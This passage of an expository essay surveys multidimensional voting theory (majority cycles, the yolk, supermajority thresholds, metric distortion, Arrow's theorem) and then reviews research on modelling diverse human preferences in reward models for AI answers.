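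In two dimensions, there can still be no policy that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer to the current one. For example, if the setter's ideal point is (0, 0) and the current policy is (1, 0), every policy she prefers lies less than 1 unit from her ideal point. If the three voters' ideal points are (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), each of those policies would be better than the current one for at most one voter.

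### Limits on where outcomes fall

Some theorists concluded from such results that "anything can happen" under majority rule. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, mention writers who thought this made a science of politics impossible. But the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that legislatures deal with many issues and their decisions are still remarkably stable.

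One explanation is that majorities rarely stray far from the centre when voters are numerous and well spread out. To make this precise, theorists use median lines, each with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Plott's condition requires every median line to pass through the same point. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all of them, so its radius r measures how far the voters are from Plott's symmetry. Miller proves that any point x beats every point more than 2r further than x from the centre of the yolk. A single vote can therefore move policy away from that centre by at most 2r.

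In the triangle, the yolk is the circle that just touches all three sides, and its radius r is 0.289. Two votes may be enough to move policy a full unit away from the centre. If we move Kemal down to 0.1 above the line between Ivo and Jana, r falls to 0.05, and moving policy the same distance takes at least 11 votes. The disagreement now has one strong axis and one weak one. Black's guarantee still doesn't hold, but an agenda setter has much less room to exploit this than in the original triangle.

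In Miller's simulations, the yolk also shrinks as the number of voters grows, with its radius roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. In a chamber of 435 members spread evenly around a centre, majority rule then works almost as if one central member decided everything. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that agenda setters can therefore move policy towards the centre much more easily than away from it.

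Polarisation weakens this reply. In Miller's example of two clusters with 218 and 217 members, similar to the parties in the US House, the yolk is much larger and lies next to the larger cluster. If one member switches sides, the yolk jumps to the other party. Despite this instability, agenda power is still limited, because the yolk shrinks again if members differ little on the second axis.

A related idea is the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. For example, the centre of the triangle covers the last proposal in the series of votes above. A party would have no reason to campaign on that proposal, since the centre would beat it and every rival it could beat. McKelvey proved in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, and Miller's computer examples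 suggest that 2r to 2.5r is typical. Several models of elections and strategic voting lead to outcomes in this set.

For Ivo, Jana and Kemal, 4r is 1.15, and a circle of that radius contains the whole triangle. The bound is therefore useful for large, well-spread electorates but barely limits a small committee.

### Voting on one dimension at a time

Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, instead attributed stability to the rules. Suppose the committee must vote on taxes and closing times separately. Black's theorem then applies to each vote, and the outcome combines the two medians. If Ivo is at (0, 0), Jana at (1, 0) and Kemal at (0.5, 0.87), with taxes as the first number and closing time as the second, the outcome is (0.5, 0), midway between Ivo and Jana.

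No change to taxes alone or closing times alone can beat this outcome, but a package that changes both can. For example, Ivo and Kemal prefer (0.2, 0.35). So the outcome is stable only while the rules forbid packages.

The outcome also depends on how the rules define the issues. If one issue ran along the side from Ivo to Kemal and the other at right angles to it, the same procedure would produce the midpoint of that side instead. No one can tell from voting records which axes are right. Voting on each issue separately therefore takes power from the person who orders the proposals and gives some of it to the person who defines the issues.

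Electoral districts may provide stability in another way. *Strategic Voting in Two-Party Legislative Elections* (2025) models two parties and two yes-or-no issues. Voters focus on the issue where their district is most likely to be decisive in the legislature. Voters' preferences then determine a single final policy, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. A single national district doesn't guarantee this.

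### Cycles in real elections

If cycles were common in practice, they should appear when people rank parties or candidates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for them in surveys of 424,413 people after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into rankings. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The exception was Peru in 2011, where the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

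They also checked every group of three options and found cycles in 5 of 8,099. If all rankings were equally likely and the electorate were large, one would expect cycles in about 8.8 percent of the groups, or about 710. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under such random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

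Cycles were rare even though opinion usually had more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella's factor analysis found two dimensions in 34 percent of the elections and three in 49 percent. They argue that preferences only have to be roughly single-peaked for cycles to be rare. Most people prefer parties near them on the left-right scale, so few rank the middle one of three parties last.

The 2017 Dutch election shows how much protection this gives. In a sample of 938, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Both margins were small, but when Barbaro and Kurella redrew the sample 10,000 times to allow for chance, there was still almost always a Condorcet winner. A cycle would have required either GroenLinks to overtake D66 while the other two results stayed the same, or both of those results to reverse while D66 stayed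 ahead of GroenLinks. Drawing more people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last would be the most direct way to reverse both, but only 50 respondents had that ranking.

Actual ballots give similar results. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. But only 74 percent of 22,309 user-created polls on a free voting website had one. Some of the failures may be ties in small groups, but the gap suggests that public elections have a Condorcet winner more often than other votes do.

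*The Core of the Party System* (Kalandrakis and Desai, 2025) gives a more cautious estimate for parties. It finds a Condorcet winner in 13.8 percent of surveys, with an upper limit of 42.3 percent. The absence of a winner doesn't imply a cycle, because two leading parties may be tied or too close to separate. According to Barbaro and Kurella, the study could identify at least one undefeated party in every election. The two studies disagree about how often one party clearly beats all the others, but neither suggests that cycles are common.

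Elections are a weak test of McKelvey's theorem, though, because voters compare only a handful of parties, most of which have taken positions along a familiar axis. Nobody can add a new party after each count to split the latest majority. The evidence shows that majority choice among a few established options is usually coherent, but it is much less informative about a committee that can amend a proposal in any direction.

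### Whether discussion brings people onto one line

People might move closer to single-peaked preferences by talking to each other. They only have to agree on what the question is about, not on the answer. If everyone comes to see energy policy as a choice between low cost and a clean environment, they can place coal, gas and wind power in the same order on that scale and still prefer different ones.

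In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, invite its members to a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then ask the original questions again. List and colleagues measured S, the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common ordering of the options. S is 1 if the same ordering fits everyone.

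| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate (broader goals for electricity) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Across all 13 issues, S rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on how towns around New Haven should share tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so the rise in S did not simply reflect people coming to want the same thing.

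S rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more about the issue at the end, and by 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, but the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the better informed may have differed in other ways. Six of the nine polls concerned electricity in Texas, so the 13 issues are less varied than they may seem.

The study is good evidence that discussion can give people a shared view of what they disagree about. It is weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion. Even after the weekend of discussion, more than a third of participants had rankings that did not fit the common line on the typical low-attention issue.

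### What remains of the chaos result

Black's guarantee for majority rule requires a single dimension with single-peaked preferences along it, but majority rule can work well in most elections without one. Once there are two dimensions, the number of dimensions matters less than how voters' positions are distributed and who can make proposals. A second dimension is unlikely to cause much trouble when a large electorate with well-spread positions chooses among five parties, but three equal factions that can amend a budget without limit may never reach a final decision.

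Majority rule is least stable when the question is who gets what. Suppose three regions have to divide $90 million by majority vote. An equal split of 30, 30 and 30 loses to 45, 45 and 0. That loses to 50, 0 and 40, which in turn loses to 0, 45 and 45. Every division loses to another one, so whoever makes the last proposal has a great deal of power. This would happen even if the regions shared the same ideology and the same idea of a good society, because each would still want more of the money.

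## Aggregation rules that work in many dimensions

When people disagree along two or more axes, a majority will usually prefer some other policy to whichever one is chosen. A group can instead require a larger majority, average people's positions, take the median on each axis, or use people's rankings to find an option whose total distance from their positions can't be far above the lowest possible. Adding dimensions makes some of these methods much harder to use but doesn't affect others.

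### Requiring a larger majority

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that in d dimensions there is always a policy that no vote can overturn if and only if a change needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. The required majority is more than half in one dimension, more than two thirds in two and more than ten elevenths in ten.

In the worst case, d + 1 voters are spread out like Ivo, Jana and Kemal, whose preferences on taxes and closing times formed a triangle. Any two of the three would support moving a policy from inside the triangle towards the side between them, so requiring a two-thirds vote doesn't protect any policy there. Similarly, with four voters at the corners of a tetrahedron, any three can gain by moving the policy towards the face they share.

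Requiring unanimity makes every policy inside the triangle stable. Crès and Ünver (2005) make this point for any number of dimensions in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. If current policy is Ivo's ideal point, Jana and Kemal cannot change it. A high threshold therefore favours whatever policy is already in force.

Having few options also limits how high the voting threshold must be to prevent cycles. Greenberg proved that with T options, requiring more than (T − 1)/T of the votes is always enough. With three parties, any threshold above two thirds works, even if voters disagree along twenty dimensions.

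Real voters are rarely spread out as awkwardly as in the worst case. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which the average voter's favourite policy is unbeatable under a "64%-majority rule", regardless of the number of dimensions. Roughly, voters' ideal points must fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) and must not gather in separate clusters. If they are spread evenly over the region, the threshold is

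1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

This is 50 percent for d = 1, 55.6 for d = 2 and 59.8 for d = 5, and it never exceeds 63.2 percent.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a large electorate is spread evenly over a triangle, with current policy at the centre. A rival policy right beside it wins the votes of nearly everybody on its own side of a line through the centre. The line that divides the voters most unevenly runs parallel to one side of the triangle. It cuts off a smaller triangle that is two thirds as wide and two thirds as tall, which contains 4/9 of the voters. The other 5/9, or 55.6 percent, are the most that any rival can win. In d dimensions the smaller copy is d/(d + 1) as large in each direction, which gives the formula. A rival can't win a larger share in any other convex region.

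The guarantee fails when opinion is polarised. If voters form three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, two of them can outvote the centre with 66.7 percent of the vote. With four equal camps at the corners of a tetrahedron, three of them have 75 percent. Two camps are less of a problem. If 70 percent of voters want one policy and 30 percent another, the average of their positions loses to the larger camp's policy by 70 to 30. The larger camp's policy is stable even under simple majority rule, but it gives the smaller camp nothing it wants.

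Crès and Ünver suggest another reason why real constitutions and company charters manage with thresholds rarely above 70 percent. Candidates usually offer ideological packages. For example, a candidate's position from left to right may determine both how many helicopters the army gets and how many kindergarten places there are. Starting from Greenberg's worst case, Crès and Ünver chose the ideological axes at random and proved that, as the number of issues grows, the average voter's position almost surely becomes stable under simple majority rule. The result depends on candidates offering only such packages, since a proposal that combined the issues differently could still beat that position. It also assumes that the axes are random, but parties don't choose their ideologies at random.

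### Taking the average

An average exists in any number of dimensions. If a person's loss is the squared distance between their ideal point and the policy, the mean position m gives the smallest total loss, because for any policy x and n people with ideal points γᵢ,

Σ|x − γᵢ|² = n|x − m|² + Σ|m − γᵢ|²

The first term is zero when x = m, and the second doesn't depend on the policy. Each additional axis only requires computing one more average.

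In the committee's triangle, the mean is the centre, where the total loss is 1. The total is 1.25 at the midpoint of the side between Ivo and Jana. Ivo and Jana prefer the midpoint, but together they gain less than Kemal loses. Unlike majority rule, the mean depends on the size of these gains and losses.

To do so, the committee must assume that a unit of squared distance is equally bad for everyone. If Kemal loses three times as much from each unit as the others do, the best policy becomes a weighted mean, and it moves from 0.29 to 0.52 above the line between Ivo and Jana. The three ideal points are the same in both cases, so the committee can't tell from them which policy is right. If people also care about some axes more than others, as Hugo did, each additional axis adds a weight per person.

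The mean also rewards exaggeration, as it would have in the village's vote on its library. Limiting the answers people can give would reduce this, but would also prevent people with extreme views from reporting them accurately.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument in 1955 for adding up people's utilities. Suppose that each person, and society as a whole, values a gamble by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

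W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

apart from a constant. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, but it doesn't determine the weights. Like votes, choices between gambles can't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. People who refuse a trade at any odds also fall outside the theorem, because its assumptions imply that a small enough risk is always acceptable for some gain.

Some people reject the theorem's assumption about society. If two patients need the same kidney equally, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose one of them directly. A weighted sum with equal weights ranks the coin toss no higher, because the expected total is the same.

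### Taking the median on each axis

The median is harder to manipulate than the mean, so a group might vote on each axis separately and combine the medians. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, study this rule and ask which issues should go on the ballot. Suppose three councillors want to spend the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | Schools | Roads | Total | Schools minus roads |
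|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | 4 | 10 | 14 | −6 |
| Priya | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

If they vote on schools and then on roads, they spend 4 on schools and 3 on roads, or 7 in all. If they vote on the total and then on the difference between the two budgets, they spend 6 on each, or 12 in all. The second ballot covers the same possible budgets, with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Lena is better off with the first ballot, while Omar and Priya are better off with the second.

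Councillors who prefer budgets closer to their own have no reason to lie on either ballot. Removing the reason to lie requires separable preferences, which means that what someone wants on one axis doesn't depend on the outcome on the other. If Omar wanted a new road only to reach a new school, he might gain by misreporting. Turning the axes can also create a reason to lie. A councillor who cares more about schools than roads can have separable preferences on the first ballot, but on the second, the total they want will depend on how the council divides it.

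Gershkov and colleagues show that well-chosen rotations can increase people's total welfare. In the example, the second ballot reduces the total squared distance from 79 to 70. The mean, which is 5 for each budget, reduces it further, to 64.

Choosing the axes is therefore a political decision. People's answers don't determine which axes are right, so two analysts whose maps fit the same survey equally well could use different axes and recommend different policies. This problem doesn't arise in one dimension, because there is no other axis to rotate towards.

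A third dimension adds another problem, because the medians can produce an outcome that everyone would agree to change. Suppose three neighbours each want to spend $3 million on a different project (a pool, a library or a park) and nothing on the other two. The median for every project is zero, so the neighbours build nothing. All three would prefer to spend $1 million on each project, which is 2.45 units from each person's ideal in straight-line distance, instead of 3. This cannot happen with two dimensions and an odd number of people.

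Yes-or-no questions cause similar trouble. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, examine cases where a majority decides each issue but the resulting package lacks majority support. For example, two of five voters support all three proposals on a ballot, and each of the other three supports a different single proposal. Every proposal passes by three votes to two. If the other three voters care equally about the proposals, they would rather see them all fail. But if each cares more about the proposal they support than about the other two together, all five voters prefer the package to passing nothing. The votes are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the package is a good outcome.

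### Choosing from rankings alone

People often find it easier to rank options than to give their exact position or say how strongly they feel. Metric distortion measures how much worse a decision can be when a voting rule uses only rankings. Theorists assume that people and options are points in some space, that each person ranks nearer options higher, and that the best option is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio between the total distance of the option it chooses and that of the best option, over all elections and all positions that fit the rankings.

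*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two voters and two options. One voter prefers A and the other prefers B, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the rule chooses A. The two options might be 2 units apart, with the first voter halfway between them and the second exactly at B. The voters' total distance from A is then 1 + 2 = 3, while their total distance from B is 1 + 0 = 1. If the rule chose B, the mirror image of this example would be just as bad. Therefore, no rule that always makes the same choice from the same rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3, even on a line.

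In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that such a rule can achieve exactly 3 in any space. Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule with the same guarantee, called Plurality Veto:

1. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. Voters take turns removing a point from whichever option they like least among those that still have points.
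3. The last option with any points wins.

Ivo, Jana and Kemal's three proposals, which formed a majority cycle, each start with one point. Ivo removes Q's point and Jana removes R's, so P wins. A different order of turns could make Q or R win, but that is harmless here because all three proposals have the same total distance from the committee, about 1.89.

The proof that this rule never does worse than 3 is short. Let w be the winner and o the best option. When a voter v removes a point from an option t, pair v with the voter u who gave t that point. The winner still has points at that moment, so v likes w at least as much as t. Then

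d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o)

The middle step uses the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The last step holds because t is u's favourite, so it is no further from u than o is. Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so adding up all the pairs shows that the voters' total distance to w is at most three times their total distance to o, regardless of the number of dimensions.

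Many familiar rules do worse, but usually not because of extra dimensions. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) lists how many dimensions each rule needs to reach its worst case. With m options, choosing the one with the most first places can have a distortion of 2m − 1 in one dimension, or 19 with ten options. So can the Borda rule, which favours options that tend to beat a randomly chosen rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual method of training AI systems on human comparisons in effect ranks answers by Borda score. The Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, reaches its worst-case distortion of 5 in two dimensions.

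Instant-runoff voting is an exception. It eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, until one option remains. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that its distortion has a fixed limit when voters and options lie on a line. In general, its worst-case distortion is at least of order √d and at most of order d·log log m, where m is the number of options and d is a measure of dimension that also works for spaces without coordinates. In a space with few dimensions, when many voters in a small area support different options, most of their next choices must be close by. In many dimensions, votes can move much further from the best option as the rule eliminates other options.

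### What a lottery adds

A rule can do better in the worst case by choosing at random. In the example with two voters, tossing a coin gives an average cost of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the distortion is 2. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) notes that no random rule can guarantee a distortion below 2, even on a line.

*On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) gives a rule with a distortion of 2 on a line. The rule uses only people's first choices and picks one of these votes at random, with higher chances for those near the middle. First choices are less useful in more dimensions. The paper proves that in d dimensions, any random rule that uses only first choices and gives nobody a reason to lie has a distortion of at least 3 − 2/(d + 1). This bound is 2 on a line and 2.33 in two dimensions, and it approaches 3 as dimensions are added.

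With full rankings, extra dimensions weaken the best possible guarantee for random rules only slightly, from 2 on a line to between 2.1126 and 2.1248 for a rule that must work in every space, whatever its number of dimensions. The best known guarantee for every space was 2.753 until August 2026, when two researchers working separately reached 2.5. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) reduced it to 2.1441. Cai and colleagues then reached 2.1248, with the main ideas of the proof coming from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

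These rules may give some chance of winning to options that most people find unacceptable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery between two well-chosen options can always achieve a distortion below 3, although the proof guarantees only a minuscule improvement. If half the voters share a favourite, a simple version achieves 7/3. No rule limited to two options can guarantee a distortion below 7/3 in every election.

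All these guarantees assume that a unit of distance lowers everyone's welfare by the same amount. Suppose 99 people would each lose 1 unit of welfare if B won, and one person would lose 10,000 if A won. Then 99 of the 100 people prefer A, but the total welfare loss is about 101 times as large under A as under B. Without some limit on how much people's stakes can differ, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

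The bound of 3 also depends on using plain distance. Squared distance obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, for measures that obey this looser version, the rule of Gkatzelis and colleagues guarantees a bound of 10, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 7 for all such measures. Both figures are also the same in any number of dimensions.

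### Where Arrow's theorem applies

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility result about voting in 1950. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one ranking for the group. Arrow asked for four properties:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings and always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
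- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their views of other options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule has all four.

The number of dimensions affects one way of escaping Arrow's theorem, although it isn't part of the theorem itself. If three options lie on a line, nobody who prefers nearer options ranks the middle one last, so only four of the six possible rankings can occur. Majority rule then satisfies Arrow's other conditions, at least with an odd number of voters and no ties. If the three options form a triangle in a plane, all six rankings can occur, depending on where people are, so the first condition applies in full to those options and the theorem holds for them.

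The other rules avoid the theorem in different ways. A supermajority rule leaves many pairs of options undecided, so it doesn't produce a complete ranking. Averages and sums of utility use information about intensity that rankings lack. The median on each axis uses positions and chooses one outcome without ranking the rest.

Plurality Veto also chooses only a winner, but its choice between two options can depend on a third. P won in the committee's example. If R withdraws, Kemal's first choice becomes Q, so Q starts with two points and P with one. With the same order of turns, Q now wins, although nobody's ranking of P and Q has changed.

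Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem about rules that choose a single winner. If at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order, every deterministic rule that never rewards lying is a dictatorship. The theorem does not apply to taking the median on each axis, because that method assumes preferences are separable and have a single peak on each axis.

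### Separating dimensions from intensity

A planner who knew everyone's exact position, and how much each unit of distance from it bothered them, could add up the dissatisfaction each option would cause and choose the option with the lowest total. This would work whether people disagreed along one axis or fifty. A planner who knew only how people ranked the options might choose one that causes three times as much dissatisfaction as the best option, even with two voters on a line. Learning how strongly people feel therefore helps a planner minimize total dissatisfaction more than reducing the number of axes does.

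The number of axes matters more to a group that wants a result no majority can overturn, or one that doesn't depend on how someone defines the issues. Both goals become harder to meet once there are two axes. Adding more axes can raise the majority needed to keep a result stable, but by much less if opinions form one broad cluster than if they split into several distant camps.

Asking people for more information may not solve the problem of intensity, because they can lie. Feldman and colleagues consider people on a line who report their exact positions and choose from a fixed list of options. A deterministic rule that never rewards a false report can still do no better than 3, the same as a rule that uses only first choices.

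## How many dimensions appear in people's preferences about AI behaviour

AI developers usually collect people's preferences by showing them a request and two possible answers from a language model (a program that generates text) and asking which answer is better. Hundreds of thousands of these choices can go into training a single model. Researchers have recently begun to look for dimensions in the choices, much as political scientists did with roll-call votes. They have reported between two and about a hundred components, but not all of these are dimensions of disagreement.

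### One score for everyone

A reward model turns people's choices into scores. It takes a request x and an answer y and produces a number r(x, y). Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the usual way to fit one, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen over the other. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. The program adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers then train the AI system to give answers with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

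The model uses the same r for everyone, so it has no dimensions of disagreement, like the baseline in Marble and Tyler's test. Suppose 70 percent of people always prefer a short answer and 30 percent always prefer a long one. The best-fitting lead for the short answer is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The lead would be the same if every person picked the short answer 70 percent of the time, so it can't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided.

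### Ideal points for AI answers

An early attempt to let people differ borrowed the spatial model almost unchanged. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, gave each person an ideal point a and assumed that people prefer nearer answers:

P(y₁ over y₂) = h(|f(y₂) − f(a)|² − |f(y₁) − f(a)|²)

Here h turns the difference into a probability, as Φ does in the voting formula. The function f places each answer, together with its request, in a space where distances match people's judgements. The program has to learn f because nobody knows in advance which differences between answers matter to people.

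To limit the number of unknowns, the model makes each ideal point a weighted average of K prototypes,

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Two prototypes put everyone on a line between them, and three put everyone in a triangle. K prototypes therefore allow at most K − 1 axes.

Extra prototypes made almost no difference to how well the model predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 59.3 percent of hidden choices correctly with one prototype, 59.7 percent with five and 59.5 percent with ten. Accuracy was nearly the same for new people, but the program gave every new person the same average position, so that test couldn't show whether personal positions help.

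The method can find differences between users when they exist. With simulated users divided among two to six invented personalities, accuracy approached 100 percent once K matched the number of personalities and there was enough data. Chen and colleagues blame the real data, because the people who collected the Reddit choices gave raters strict rules for judging summaries and kept only raters whose judgments matched their own often enough. Choices made under an employer's rules mostly reflect what the employer wants. In a set of AI-generated images gathered with similar rules, different users disagreed about only 701 of 12,487 pairs.

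### Personal weights on shared scores

Low-rank reward models, such as the one Bose and colleagues call LoRe, replace the single score with a few shared scoring functions R₁ to R_B. Each person i has a weight for each function:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y)

For example, suppose one function measures brevity and another measures warmth. The first answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and the second scores 0 and 1. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2 scores the answers 1.6 and 0.2 overall, and so prefers the first with 80 percent probability. Someone with the opposite weights scores them 0.4 and 0.8, and prefers the first with 40 percent probability.

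The program learns the functions from many people's choices at once. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which takes far less data.

Bose and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries and on PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and judged their answers. They trained the model on 643 PRISM participants and tested it on another 643. For Reddit they had 20 raters in each group. These are the shares of hidden choices by new people that each method predicted correctly:

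| Data | Sample choices per new person | One score for everyone | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit, 100 choices from each training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 choices from each training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

The ten-point gain on PRISM is similar to the gain Marble and Tyler got by placing Americans on one political axis. Both models still get about three answers in ten wrong.

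Some of LoRe's advantage over a single score may arise because the single-score model was poorly trained. On the Reddit data, the advantage shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both methods had more training data. The PRISM models learned from only about 2,500 choices, so a better-trained single score might narrow the gap there too. PRISM participants also held their own conversations, so a person's weights could partly reflect the subjects they like to discuss.

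The results are good evidence that people differ in predictable ways, but they don't show how many such ways there are. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 functions and chose the number using held-out data, but they don't report what it was.

Even that number would be larger than the number of axes, because the weights add up to 1, so B functions allow at most B − 1 axes. The weights also can't be negative, so a person who dislikes warmth needs a separate function that rewards coldness. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights, which lets one function represent both tastes. Its raters are simulated, with weights on the six moral foundations of the revised questionnaire, so the experiments can't show how many functions real people need.

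The idea that people apply the same criteria with different weights has some independent support. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared pairs of AI-written stories and agreed with each other barely more often than chance (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pattern of ratings suggested that readers weighted the same qualities differently and were not just judging carelessly.

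Some researchers fix the number of dimensions themselves. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses 15 dimensions, which a language model found and named, to describe preferences about AI answers. It also uses 15 for preferences about wine, which suggests that the number was chosen for convenience.

### Components of answers

Many datasets of comparisons don't record who made each choice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for structure in 550,000 such choices, some made by people and some by an AI model. They used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis and finds the directions in which data vary most.

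A language model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), with 2,048 entries in the smallest model they used. For every choice, the researchers took the difference

z = φ(x, chosen answer) − φ(x, rejected answer)

and found perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which z varied most. Each direction gives a scoring function, vⱼ·φ(x, y). To adapt to a new taste, the program gives more weight to the functions that best predict a few sample choices.

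Adding functions improved predictions until there were about 100, and most of the best ones were among the first 40. One test measured preferences for five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. After five sample choices for each quality, average accuracy was 90.0 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for a single score. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8 percent, which is nearly three quarters of that gain. With a larger language model, the better of two random sets achieved about a third of the gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having many functions to choose from.

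Neither 40 nor 100 measures how many ways people disagree. If answers vary in length, politeness and accuracy, the analysis could find three components even when everybody prefers short, polite and accurate answers. The tests have the same limitation, because each "user" represented a quality such as humour, rather than a person with a mixture of tastes.

### Matching a divided vote

If several people judge the same pair of answers, a researcher can see how divided they are without knowing who they are. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small group, or ensemble, of scoring functions to these vote shares. Function j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble predicts that the share of people who prefer y₁ is

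Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)]

where the last factor is 1 if function j gives y₁ the higher score and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of people prefer y₁, a single function has to predict either 100 or 0 percent, so it is wrong by at least 30 points. Two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the vote exactly.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight functions on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human raters. On requests not used to fit the ensembles, two to four functions matched the votes better than any single function could. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

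Six functions don't imply six kinds of people. Suppose the public splits evenly on each of two pairs of answers. Half the people might prefer the first answer in both pairs and the other half the second, or all four combinations of preferences might be equally common. People would differ along one axis in the first case and two in the second, but the vote shares would be identical. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes.

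A small ensemble would also work however many dimensions a society's disagreements have. Suppose the ensemble consists of the preferences of k people chosen at random. If a share p of the public prefers an answer, the expected squared error of the ensemble's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people this is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points, even if the public disagrees along a thousand axes. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the ensemble size depends only on the acceptable error.

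### Describing people in words

A person's values might also fit into a short written description. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read a rater's past answers and write a profile of the values behind them. A second model then used the profile to predict the rater's other answers. They measured the usable information that the profile kept as

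(L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_examples)

where L is the average prediction error when the model knows nothing about the rater (L₀), has read the profile, or has read the past answers themselves. Profiles kept over 70 percent of the information in each of four large sets of data. They also predicted answers better than demographic details did, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was a good guide.

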